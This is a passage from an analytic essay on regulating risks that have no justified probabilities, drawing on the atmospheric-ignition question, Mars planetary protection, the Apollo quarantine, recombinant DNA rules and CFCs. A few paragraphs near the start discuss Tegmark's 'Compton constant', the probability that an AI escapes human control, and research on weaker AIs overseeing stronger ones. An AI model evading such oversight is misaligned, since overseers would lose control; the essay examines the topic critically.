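The best-known number in this story, three in a million, has poor support. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Arthur Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her as writing that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had proved greater than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. In her account, three in a million was the limit on acceptable risk, and the estimate was an unstated lower number. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit corresponds to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

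Bethe rejected the idea when another scientist revived the figure in 1975. He wrote that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In the interview with Horgan he gave another explanation, that Compton had never seen the calculations and kept worrying. Compton's memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956) does not match either version of the number. In it, Compton recalled agreeing with Oppenheimer that they must not make the bombs without a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. That requirement put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead.

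Nobody has produced a calculation from the 1940s that yields three in a million, and LA-602 does not contain one. The number has also changed in later accounts. Horgan and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) both give it as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large.

The Guardian was reporting a proposal to apply Compton's supposed method to AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three of his students had defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark, who put it at 90%, wanted companies to calculate it before building such a system. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he told the newspaper. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a figure, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

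The students' paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, mostly concerns the narrower question of how often a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. Its model is fitted to contests such as debates and games of deception, and in its examples the overseer's success fell as the gap in ability grew. The model is more explicit than an unexplained guess, and other researchers can challenge each assumption. But turning success rates in a game into a probability that humanity loses control requires further assumptions about what companies will build, how they will supervise it and what the AI will try to do. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to deductive estimates, made the year before, applies to those assumptions, since putting them in a formula does not make them widely accepted. The same difficulty applies to Tegmark's later statement to CBS News, reported in September 2026 in *Humans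 are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, that an unfettered race would carry a probability "way above 50%" of losing control within a few decades. A sceptic would need to see how he got from his earlier estimate to this one, and how the evidence supports either.

The name "Compton constant" is also unfortunate because the percentage associated with Compton came from a magazine article. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller justified their confidence by comparing two physical rates under assumptions chosen to make disaster more likely. A company could publish a Compton constant of 2% without a comparable argument to support it.

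Häggström accepts that there are no reliable probabilities for the danger of releasing new AI models, though he personally puts it in double-digit percentages. He thinks the lack of reliable numbers is a reason for more caution, and that developers should have to show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict development. Compton's recollection in *Atomic Quest* supports Häggström's position, but a few physicists could answer Compton and Oppenheimer's question with an energy balance.

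## Planetary quarantine, a policy built on a probability formula

Planetary quarantine, now usually called planetary protection, is the practice of keeping spacecraft from carrying living things between worlds. It covers forward contamination, in which microbes from Earth reach a place such as Mars, and back contamination, in which an extraterrestrial organism reaches Earth. Nobody has seen Earth microbes spread on another planet or found an extraterrestrial organism.

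Forward contamination could harm any native life on Mars, or lead scientists to "discover" organisms that an earlier probe had brought. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967) pointed out in *Contamination of Mars* that one microbe dividing only once a month could, if nothing limited its growth, make Martian soil as dense with microbes as Earth's within a decade, though it was uncertain whether any microbe could divide there. Space scientists wrote a probability into the quarantine rule itself, whereas American officials had made nuclear policy almost without stating probabilities.

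### The Sagan-Coleman formula

In the mid-1960s the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman proposed choosing an acceptable total risk of contaminating Mars and calculating from it how clean each spacecraft had to be. They wanted a 99.9% chance of completing 1,200 experiments on Mars before contaminating it.

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, took up the idea at a meeting in Florence in May 1964. Sagan and colleagues recalled that each study group member present gave his best estimate of every quantity in the formula. COSPAR then recommended that the probability of a single live microbe aboard a lander be below 1 in 10,000, and that an unsterilised orbiter or flyby have at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of accidentally hitting the planet. In 1969, according to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, COSPAR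 capped the total probability of contaminating a planet during the period of biological exploration at 1 in 1,000. Each spacefaring nation received a share of that probability, and NASA divided its share among missions.

For a single mission, the probability of contamination is roughly a product:

P(contamination) ≈ N × R × S × I × L × G

N is the number of microbes on the spacecraft before sterilisation, and R is the fraction that survives it. S is the chance that a microbe survives the journey, I the chance that the spacecraft reaches the surface, L the chance that the microbe gets loose, and G the chance that it then grows and spreads. Multiplying the first five gives m, the expected number of live microbes released, so the formula shortens to m × G. Engineers could study most of the factors in m with laboratory tests and crash data, but they had no comparable way to measure G.

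*A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, based on comments to a NASA subcommittee in December 1965, found that Sagan and Coleman had used the wrong kind of logarithm. COSPAR's limits, combined with their other estimates, also implied about 555 lander launches in roughly a decade. With a more plausible 30 landers, the limit on live microbes could have been nearly twenty times looser for the same total risk.

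### What happens when the growth estimate changes

Under the rules for Mars landers, a lander cleaned to the level of the two Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, may carry 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. Heat sterilisation is assumed to cut that to 30. The table assumes that every surface spore survives the trip and gets loose, and it ignores the spores sealed inside. It also assumes that the mission has a limit of 1 in 10,000, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models* (Harrison and North, 1973) uses as an illustration. The table uses the exact form of the calculation, 1 − (1 − G)ᵐ, because the simple product can exceed 1.

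| Estimate of G | Origin | Cleaned lander, 300,000 spores | Sterilised lander, 30 spores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Sagan and Coleman, 1965 | Practically certain | About 1 in 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Extreme upper limit, 1970 review | Practically certain | About 1 in 330 |
| 1 in a million | NASA's choice for Viking | About 1 in 4 | About 1 in 33,000 |
| 3 in a billion | Best estimate, 1970 review | About 1 in 1,100 | About 1 in 11 million |
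| 1 in 10 billion | Upper bound for most of the surface, 1978 review | About 1 in 33,000 | About 1 in 330 million |

Even the sterilised lander fails the test by a factor of about 2,600 under the 1965 growth estimate, while an unsterilised lander passes under the 1978 estimate. The calculation is otherwise the same, so the decision to sterilise depends entirely on which estimate one believes.

### Successive estimates of growth on Mars

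Estimates of G varied by ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978, according to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006). In 1970, the Space Science Board of the US National Academies gave a best estimate of 3 in a billion, with less than one chance in a thousand that G exceeded 1 in 10,000. NASA adopted 1 in a million for Viking, about 300 times the best estimate and a hundredth of the upper limit. At that value, the complete landers had to be heated to kill any microbes on them, but the orbiters did not.

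Viking then found strong oxidants in the soil and no detectable organic compounds, which made Mars look even harsher. The committee that reviewed the results concluded that no Earth organism could grow near the surface outside the polar regions. COSPAR's rule still required a number. In the National Academies' *Excerpts from the 1978 Report*, the committee says it knew of "no quantitative basis" for turning "extremely low" into a probability, but "reluctantly" recommends a value below 1 in 10 billion. It multiplied six guesses to reach that value, including less than 1 in 100 for suitable liquid water and far less than 1 in 1,000 for the absence of powerful oxidants. For the polar caps, it recommended a value below 1 in 10 million.

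Estimates of the probability of growth on Jupiter also varied widely. A 1974 report put it at 1 in 10 million, and a 1976 report put it below 1 in 100 trillion, more than ten million times lower.

Scientists did revise the Mars estimates in response to evidence. Viking's results gave them good reason to lower the figures, and Klein (1993) reported in *Planetary protection issues for the MESUR mission* that a workshop was nearly unanimous that the 1978 values were right or still too high. Listing the factors also showed what future missions should measure. These are real benefits of using numbers, much like those Hickman claims for forecasts, but they don't show that 1 in a million was a better basis for sterilising Viking than 1 in a billion would have been.

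### Trouble with the multiplication

In 1967, Sagan and colleagues responded to critics who thought the standards far too strict. They admitted that they were "very ignorant of the relevant parameters", but said that anyone who wanted to relax the standards should bear the burden of proof. Ignorance was thus their reason for keeping strict limits, although it also undermined the numbers from which COSPAR had derived those limits.

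Harrison and North, who worked at the Stanford Research Institute, found a deeper problem with the formula. It treats each microbe's chance of contaminating Mars as independent, so releasing a thousand times as many makes contamination about a thousand times as likely. But scientists were mostly uncertain about conditions on Mars, which all the microbes would share. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Mars suits every Earth microbe, and otherwise it kills them all. The risk of contamination is then 1 in 10,000 whether one microbe is released or a thousand, but the formula gives about 1 in 10 for a thousand. In that extreme case, sterilisation would help only if it removed practically every microbe.

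Harrison and North also doubted that experts could judge such tiny probabilities directly. A royal flush in five-card poker has a probability of about 1.5 in a million. An expert who gives an event a 1 in a million chance should therefore prefer to bet on the royal flush, but they were not confident that the expert would.

They still thought subjective probability was the only meaningful kind for this problem, and recommended a more detailed model that separated soft landings from crashes and dry regions from places that might hold water. *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* took a similar approach and estimated a 6 in a million chance of contamination for each Viking lander. A more detailed model makes the assumptions easier to criticise, but someone still has to supply them.

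### From probabilities to categories

By the late 1970s NASA wanted simpler rules with less mathematics. Dividing the permitted risk had become awkward as missions grew longer and visited several bodies. The Stanford Research Institute's *A New Methodology to Integrate Planetary Quarantine Requirements into Mission Planning* (1975) had already warned that there was no systematic way to allocate probabilities among the events of a complex mission, and that allocating them hid the trade-off between avoiding contamination and learning about the planet.

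In 1982 NASA proposed replacing the calculation with categories, and COSPAR agreed in 1984. The category depends on a mission's destination and what it will do there. Category I, for bodies of no interest to the study of life's origins, has no requirements. Category II requires little more than paperwork. Categories III and IV cover flybys, orbiters and landers at places such as Mars, with increasingly strict controls. Category V covers every mission that returns to Earth.

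A National Research Council task group endorsed the change in 1992. Its report, the National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report*, calls further attempts to estimate growth on Mars "purely subjective" without crucial data. It also shows how little use the old formula was. Under that formula, even with the 1978 growth figure, a spacecraft could carry about 100 billion microbes, or 100,000 on every square centimetre, and still meet COSPAR's limit of 1 in 1,000.

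The task group nevertheless recommended cleaning all Mars landers to at least the standard Viking had met before sterilisation, and sterilising any that carried life-detection experiments. Its main reason was that modern instruments could detect single cells, so even dead microbes from Earth could spoil the search for life. This policy is robust in the sense that Narayanan and Kapoor allow, because it would be justified even if the chance of growth were zero.

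Categories also involve more judgement than they seem to. The 2006 review noted that a fixed cleaning standard, combined with any limit on contamination, implies some value for the probability of growth, though officials had stopped writing that value down. They could still change the rules as knowledge changed. In 2002, for example, COSPAR required sterilisation for equipment entering "special regions" of Mars, where liquid water might exist, whether or not the mission was looking for life.

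### The 2012 report on icy bodies

The formula remained in use for missions to the icy moons of the outer solar system. Jupiter's moon Europa probably has an ocean beneath its ice, and COSPAR required the probability of contaminating such an ocean to stay below 1 in 10,000 per mission. In 2000 a National Research Council committee worked through an example for Europa. It multiplied the number of microbes aboard by seven main factors and got a probability of 3.8 in 100,000, less than half the limit.

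In 2012 another National Academies committee rejected the method. It said that nobody could confidently estimate the factors even to within orders of magnitude, except for the chance of landing where the surface exchanges material with the ocean. Biologists had grown only a small fraction of microbial species in the laboratory, so even the number of microbes aboard a spacecraft was uncertain. If that number is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, the formula's result is uncertain by at least as much.

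The factors were also not independent. Suppose that 1 microbe in 100 can survive the vacuum of space and 1 in 100 can survive the radiation. Multiplying gives 1 survivor in 10,000. But if the same microbes withstand both, the true figure is 1 in 100, and the mission is a hundred times riskier than calculated. The Europa example assumed that spaceflight and radiation together would reduce the number of microbes by a factor of between a million and 100 billion, although some of the same deaths were counted under both. Other assumptions could overstate the risk. Assuming that every microbe delivered to Europa would grow could lead to cleaning requirements that no engineer could meet.

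The committee instead proposed seven yes-or-no questions about whether current data supported a reason to relax precautions. A yes to any of the first six would free the mission from strict requirements, and a yes to only the seventh would call for moderate heating of sealed parts. If every answer was no, NASA would have to sterilise the spacecraft or cancel the mission. The committee would accept a probability calculated by multiplying factors only if data firmly established the value, variation and independence of every factor. COSPAR nevertheless kept probabilistic requirements for Europa for years afterwards.

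This history supports claim A, that AI extinction probabilities should not inform policy, but only by analogy. Space agencies regulated themselves for two decades with numbers that lacked an empirical basis, and expert reviewers later found that those numbers could mislead in either direction. The 2012 committee's objection closely resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to deductive estimates. It would also apply to Tokson's method of multiplying the probabilities of the stages of extinction, unless each probability is well supported.

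The same report is evidence against claim B, that restrictive policy needs a justified probability. It called the probabilities indefensible but still recommended strict controls, up to cancelling a mission, where the evidence could not rule out harm. Planetary quarantine is an imperfect test of the claim because the rules mostly bound government agencies that had agreed to follow them, although the quarantine for the first Moon landings had legal force over individuals.

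### The Apollo quarantine

Few scientists expected life on the Moon, which has no air and is exposed to intense radiation. But nobody had examined a lunar sample, and a harmful organism could in principle have spread across the Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 required countries to avoid harmful changes to Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. An Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, which included public health and agriculture officials, oversaw the precautions. NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) records that the agency considered several places to house returning crews and built a Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston.

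On 16 July 1969, the day Apollo 11 took off, NASA issued a regulation that let its administrator quarantine any person, animal or object exposed to extraterrestrial material. Anyone who wilfully broke the rules risked a fine of up to $5,000 or a year in prison. The astronauts stayed in isolation until 21 days after they left the Moon, while scientists exposed mice, quail, fish, insects and plants to lunar dust. Three weeks was long enough for many known infections to become apparent, but there was no evidence about how long a lunar infection would take.

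The quarantine leaked from the start. The capsule's vents opened to the outside air as it descended. NASA had considered lifting the capsule onto the recovery ship with the crew sealed inside, but chose to have a swimmer open the hatch in the Pacific and pass in isolation suits, so air and dust from the cabin could escape. A dangerous organism able to live in seawater could have entered the ocean before the astronauts reached the laboratory in Houston. At the laboratory, gloves and seals failed, and technicians exposed to lunar material had to join the quarantine.

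NASA also quarantined the crews of Apollo 12 and Apollo 14 (Apollo 13 never landed on the Moon). It dropped the requirement before Apollo 15 flew in 1971 because samples from three landings had shown no sign of life.

A defender of claim B could say that such a porous quarantine was never justified. That is a fair criticism of how NASA carried it out, but the breaches support a tighter quarantine at least as much as they support having none. The defender could also call the policy robust, since the laboratory protected the samples from Earth's microbes too. But confining healthy people achieved nothing if the Moon was lifeless, and it still seems reasonable given what was at stake. The case therefore counts against a strict version of claim B, but only mildly, because the confinement affected few people and lasted three weeks.

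## Recombinant DNA research, 1973 to 1982

During the years when NASA quarantined astronauts to guard against organisms that probably did not exist, molecular biologists began to worry about organisms they were about to make.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms outside a living cell. They cut the DNA with enzymes that leave matching ends, then attach the piece they want to a carrier that can copy itself inside a cell. The carrier is usually a virus or a plasmid, a small loop of DNA separate from a bacterium's chromosome. A bacterium that takes in the carrier copies the foreign DNA every time it divides. By 1976 researchers had put genes from toads and fruit flies into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium common in the human gut.

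### Tumour-virus genes in a gut bacterium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in laboratory animals, to that of a virus that infects bacteria. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* recounts that he planned to copy the hybrid in *E. coli*, and that colleagues led by Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory objected. If the bacteria escaped and settled in people's intestines, they might spread the tumour virus's genes and might also pass them to other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

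Millions of people had received SV40 by accident in early polio vaccines, with little sign that it had made them ill. But natural exchange of genes between bacteria had spread antibiotic resistance widely within twenty years, so one step in the feared chain of events had a precedent. Nobody had seen the later steps, in which a gene carried by gut bacteria would enter human cells and cause cancer.

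Some critics worried more broadly that interfering with evolution would eventually cause disasters nobody could foresee. The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* distinguishes this more conjectural danger from the immediate danger posed by a new organism. The rules that followed dealt almost entirely with the immediate danger, which scientists could at least break into steps.

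### The moratorium and Asilomar

In July 1973 scientists at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids voted to send an open letter to the heads of the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine, suggesting a committee to study the possible hazards of recombinant DNA. The Academy set one up under Paul Berg. A year later the committee asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). The first would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The committee also asked scientists to think carefully before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to defer that work.

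The committee acknowledged that its concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments. It did not estimate the probability of harm. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first voluntary one in the history of science and says that everyone observed it, though many scientists protested.

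In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. They included 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 press representatives and four lawyers. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records agreement that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers strong enough to contain the new organisms. The barriers should match the estimated risk, though the organisers conceded that estimating it would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They wanted to defer a few experiments, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

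As Sagan and his colleagues did with Mars, the organisers treated ignorance as a reason for caution. But they planned for the rules to be strictest at the start and loosen later, and they said that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected.

The conference's most useful technical idea was to weaken the bacteria so that they could not live outside the laboratory. Air filters and locked doors depend on people using them properly, whereas weakened bacteria are safer even when someone makes a mistake. The organisers thought such strains could improve safety by many orders of magnitude, but wanted scientists to test that rigorously before relying on it.

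### Ranking experiments by danger

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for a large share of American biomedical research, adopted the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules. Its advisory committee then spent more than a year working on stricter ones. In December 1975 the members met to compare three drafts line by line and voted on each item. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, released the final guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines acknowledged that the hazards could only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon" until there were firm experimental data. The NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) adds that there was no known case of the technique producing a hazardous agent.

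The guidelines set four levels of physical containment:

- **P1** was an ordinary laboratory with open benches and standard good practice.
- **P2** limited access during experiments and required safety cabinets for work that threw large amounts of fine droplets into the air.
- **P3** separated the laboratory from public areas, drew air inwards and confined all work with open vessels to cabinets.
- **P4** was a sealed facility with airlocks, showers, sterilised waste and gas-tight cabinets that staff worked in through attached gloves.

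Biological containment had three levels. EK1 used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had kept for decades. K-12 did not usually colonise a normal bowel, even when people swallowed large doses, and it multiplied little, if at all, as it passed through. For EK2, scientists had to genetically weaken the bacteria or the DNA carrier until the foreign DNA had at most a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving in a natural environment. EK3 required further confirmation, but the committee had not yet decided which tests would provide it.

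Scientists then had to combine the two scales. The table gives the main requirements for experiments with viral DNA and for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher inserts unsorted fragments of an organism's DNA into K-12.

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Low-hazard bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Plants without known pathogens or dangerous products | P2 and EK1 |
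| Cold-blooded vertebrates that make no potent toxin | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Adult tissue from primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Animal viruses | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

An experiment like Berg's, which would put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, belonged in the bottom row. No EK3 bacteria existed, so in practice the researcher needed a P4 facility and an EK2 strain. Fewer than 30 facilities in the United States had the potential to meet the P4 standard, and the committee had approved its first EK2 system only in April 1976. A researcher who later showed that the cloned piece contained no harmful regions could move the work to P3 with EK2.

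The committee ranked DNA from species closely related to humans as more dangerous for two reasons. A bacterium that made a hormone or enzyme resembling a human one seemed more likely to disturb the human body, and monkey tissue was more likely than fish tissue to contain a virus that could infect people. Neither reason required a probability, because someone can have good grounds for thinking monkey DNA is riskier than bean DNA without knowing whether either is dangerous.

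But a ranking does not show how strict the top or bottom of the scale should be. P4 was a waste of money if every experiment was harmless, and it might not have been enough if the worst experiment was sufficiently dangerous. Some of the steps in between were also nearly arbitrary. The committee split eight to four over whether DNA from the embryos, eggs or sperm of cold-blooded vertebrates could move down from EK2 to EK1. Supporters argued that these tissues were less likely to carry viruses, while opponents said viruses were not the main concern with such animals, so the type of tissue should make no difference.

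The guidelines did set one demanding numerical limit, a survival rate of at most 1 in 100 million for EK2. Scientists could test this rate, unlike the growth probability in the planetary quarantine formula, by growing the bacteria, exposing them to hostile conditions and counting the survivors. But the limit was a proportion, so if a flask held a trillion bacteria and all of them escaped, 10,000 could survive without breaching it. The limit also did not measure harm, since a surviving bacterium might do none.

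### Attempts to calculate the risk

NIH attempted a fuller calculation in August 1976, two months after it had released the guidelines. It took a hypothetical low-risk experiment and listed eight things that must all happen before anyone came to harm. The bacterium must:

1. contain foreign genes
2. escape from the experiment
3. survive outside
4. become established somewhere it can multiply
5. reach other living things in sufficient numbers
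6. carry a gene for a harmful protein
7. make that protein
8. make enough of it to do damage

The first step was certain by design. For the next three, NIH thought the available data might support probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. It had no relevant knowledge about the last four, so it treated them as certain. Multiplying the eight probabilities gives 1 in a trillion.

Setting the probability of each unknown step to 1 is a sound way to deal with ignorance, because the result is an upper limit if the other three figures are right. The Los Alamos physicists did something similar when they exaggerated every doubtful quantity in calculating whether a bomb could ignite the air. But NIH pointed out that the figure had to be compared with the number of bacteria in the experiment and adjusted for how long the work lasted. With a trillion bacteria in a flask, the expected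 number to complete the chain is one, so the calculation could not show that the experiment was safe. It also treats each bacterium's escape as a separate event, although a broken flask releases them together. Harrison and North found the same error in the Mars formula.

Another calculation was more reassuring. Foreign genes are usually a burden to a bacterium, so a modified strain should grow more slowly than its natural competitors. In NIH's example, a strain that made up 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than its competitors would fall to one in a million within 207 generations, or between eight and nine days if the bacteria divided every hour. The exception was a gene that helped the bacterium, such as one for antibiotic resistance where people used antibiotics. This was a reason to restrict resistance genes in particular, even without an estimate of how many people they might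 harm.

Robin Holliday also estimated the risk in 1977, using an event tree, a diagram that follows an accident through its possible steps and attaches a probability to each. *Probability of establishing chimeric plasmids in natural populations of bacteria* (1977), published in *Science*, gave formulas for the chance that plasmids in weakened bacteria would become established in nature, with numerical examples. In *Containing Recombinant DNA*, Lincoln, Landis and Gray (1979) used fault-tree analysis, which works backwards from an escape to the failures that could cause it. They applied it to the containment facilities at Fort Detrick in Maryland and suggested changes that would cut the chance of an escape from one in 15 years to one in 22.

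That is a reduction of about a third, and it gave managers something specific to improve. The analysis also implied that an escape could be expected within a normal working career, even at a specialised site. But the dispute was largely about whether escaped organisms would harm anyone, which the analysis did not address.

The best evidence on spread came from ordinary laboratory accidents. A review covered 36 small outbreaks between 1925 and 1975, with more than 1,000 infections by known disease agents. It found no infection in anyone who had not been in the laboratory building or associated with the laboratory, although almost all the outbreaks occurred where there was no genuine effort to control contaminated air, waste and laundry. These outbreaks were a usable reference class for the public's risk from an infection that shows itself quickly. They were much less useful for a gene that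 might cause cancer, because years could pass before anyone noticed, and by then the bacteria carrying it might have spread too far to remove.

Experiments could show more than calculations. NIH funded work to assess the risks, and in 1979 Rowe and Martin used polyoma to test fears about what tumour virus genes could do when bacteria carried them. Polyoma was safer for this than SV40 because NIH had found no evidence that polyoma infected humans.

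### Public alarm and looser rules

Scientists left Asilomar thinking they had calmed the public, but according to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers that had paid the subject little attention began running exaggerated prophecies of disaster, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later. Critics doubted that molecular biologists should write their own rules, and one compared them to arsonists who had formed a fire brigade.

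The quarrel was especially bitter in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the research came under a local moratorium. George Wald, a Nobel laureate, supported efforts to ban the work at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Time reported that James Watson, another laureate and a signatory of the 1974 letter, called the critics "kooks" and "incompetents".

The NIH guidelines applied to research that NIH supported, and the penalty for breaking them was the loss of that support. Other federal agencies adopted the same rules, but private companies using their own money had no legal duty to follow them. This gap worried Congress, but none of the 1977 bills to extend the rules to industry became law. Many companies voluntarily submitted their work for NIH approval, and some states and localities passed their own rules.

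NIH made its first major revision to the guidelines in December 1978, then changed them about every three months, relaxing them in stages until 1982. It could do this without waiting for Congress, an advantage it had foreseen in 1976 when it listed the relative inflexibility of law as an argument against legislation. The planetary quarantine rules had changed much more slowly, partly because evidence about Mars came only when a spacecraft reached the planet.

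### A cheap precaution or a costly scare

The case for the precautions is that they were temporary and fairly narrow. The moratorium lasted about seven months and covered two types of experiment. Most research then resumed under rules that its organisers expected to loosen. In February 1977, The Guardian's *Genetic engineering* reported that American programmes were "taking off fast" under the NIH guidelines and that European geneticists were starting work they had delayed. The precautions also gave scientists time to develop weaker bacteria and find out how they behaved.

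Watson later took the opposite view, that the affair had been a costly scare without evidence. He had a point about the evidence, since Berg's committee had acknowledged the lack of it in its own letter. The same *Guardian* article reports that some geneticists regretted the consequences of acting responsibly, because the press had portrayed them as creators of monsters. Their warning had given the public a reason to think that the danger was established.

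There were also direct costs. A P3 laboratory needed a cabinet costing about $5,000 for every three workers, and refitting an older building's air system cost about $200 per square foot. At 1976 prices, a 600-square-foot laboratory for six people in such a building would have cost roughly $130,000 to equip and refit. Two small P4 rooms cost about $750,000. Some scientists had to wait for facilities to be built or for the required bacteria to be developed before they could begin, and the weakened strains were so fragile that they were hard to grow even in the laboratory.

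Delay could also have harmed patients. Researchers hoped that bacteria would make human insulin and human growth hormone. At the time, doctors could obtain the growth hormone only from corpses. In 1976 these benefits were also speculative, because nobody had shown that bacteria could reliably make proteins from animal genes. Anyone who dismissed the hazards for lack of evidence could not consistently treat the medicines as certain. Gains in basic knowledge were much more certain, and any restriction would slow them.

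The 1974 pause seems justified given what people knew at the time. It was short, it covered the experiments with the clearest route to harm, and the damage from wrongly allowing them might have been irreversible. The details of the 1976 guidelines are harder to defend, because they were considerably stricter than the Asilomar recommendations even though no new evidence of harm had appeared. NIH's own example was a plasmid carrying a part of SV40 that did not cause cancer. The Asilomar wording would have allowed that work with minimal containment, while the new guidelines required P3 or P4.

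None of these precautions was robust in the sense that Narayanan and Kapoor allow, because if the hazard was imaginary, they mostly wasted time and money, apart from some general improvement in laboratory safety. Officials also had no justified probability of harm. The case would therefore count against claim B, that restrictive policy needs such a probability, if the policy had been restrictive in the relevant sense.

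The early limits on recombinant DNA research were only partly the kind of restriction that claim B forbids. Scientists chose to observe the moratorium, and NIH applied its guidelines as conditions on its own grants. It did much the same in 2014, when the US government paused funding for certain virus experiments. Losing a grant could be almost as restrictive as a ban, because a biologist might have no other way to continue. Still, a defender of claim B can accept the guidelines as a funding policy. The Cambridge moratorium comes closer to what claim B forbids, but it is easier to dismiss as a mistake, since eminent biologists openly disagreed about it at the time.

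The case offers some support, by analogy, for claim A, that AI extinction probabilities should not inform policy. The committee chose its rules without an overall probability, and the one-in-a-trillion figure came too late to affect them. The useful numbers were for things people could test, such as how many bacteria survived or how often a containment system failed.

### Mirror bacteria

Since December 2024, scientists have been calling on one another not to build mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. As of late 2026 none exist, so there are no past accidents from which to estimate how often accidents would happen.

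The call to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria goes further than Asilomar did in one respect. Berg and his colleagues wanted most experiments to resume behind barriers, so that scientists could learn about the danger by working with small amounts of the actual organisms. Nobody can test a mirror bacterium without first building one, so people who want to prevent its creation must argue from chemistry and biology alone. Claim B does not apply while scientists hold back by choice. A law against making mirror bacteria would test the claim much better than anything NIH did in 1976, because the law's supporters would have to justify compulsion by explaining how the harm would occur, without data on how often it does.

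## The US ban on CFC aerosols, 1974 to 1978

In 1978 the US government stopped private companies from selling certain CFC aerosols because chemists had worked out how they could cause harm, although nobody had yet observed the damage. A law against mirror bacteria would place the same kind of restriction on an industry that does not yet exist.

The products were deodorants, hair sprays and other aerosols that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to force the contents out of the can. CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, have low toxicity and react with very little, so manufacturers had adopted them as safer replacements for the poisonous and flammable gases in early refrigerators. Cosmetic and convenience aerosols made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, according to *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021).

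Claim B, that restrictive policy needs a justified probability, clearly applies to this ban because the government restricted what private companies could sell. The National Institutes of Health, by contrast, had mostly set conditions on its own grants.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, between about 10 and 30 miles up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage plants. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that CFCs would thin this layer. Their argument had four steps:

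1. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they build up there.
2. Over several years, air currents carry them into the stratosphere.
3. Above most of the ozone, they meet strong ultraviolet light that never reaches the ground. It splits chlorine atoms off them.
4. The chlorine destroys ozone through a pair of reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, which leaves ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a single oxygen atom to form ordinary oxygen, which frees the chlorine to react with more ozone. The chlorine is therefore a catalyst. One atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound such as hydrogen chloride, so a fairly small amount of CFCs could affect the whole planet.

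By 1974 chemists had measured in the laboratory how fast both reactions happen and how CFCs absorb ultraviolet light. James Lovelock, a British scientist, had also found one of the main CFCs in the lower atmosphere in roughly the quantity that manufacturers had produced, which supported the first step. But nobody had measured CFCs in the stratosphere, found chlorine atoms or chlorine monoxide there, or seen ozone decline as a result.

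Some of this evidence arrived before the ban. By 1977 researchers had detected chlorine and chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, and participants in a NASA workshop concluded that the two reactions were destroying ozone at high altitude. The total loss remained uncertain, as it depended on many other reactions and on how air moved.

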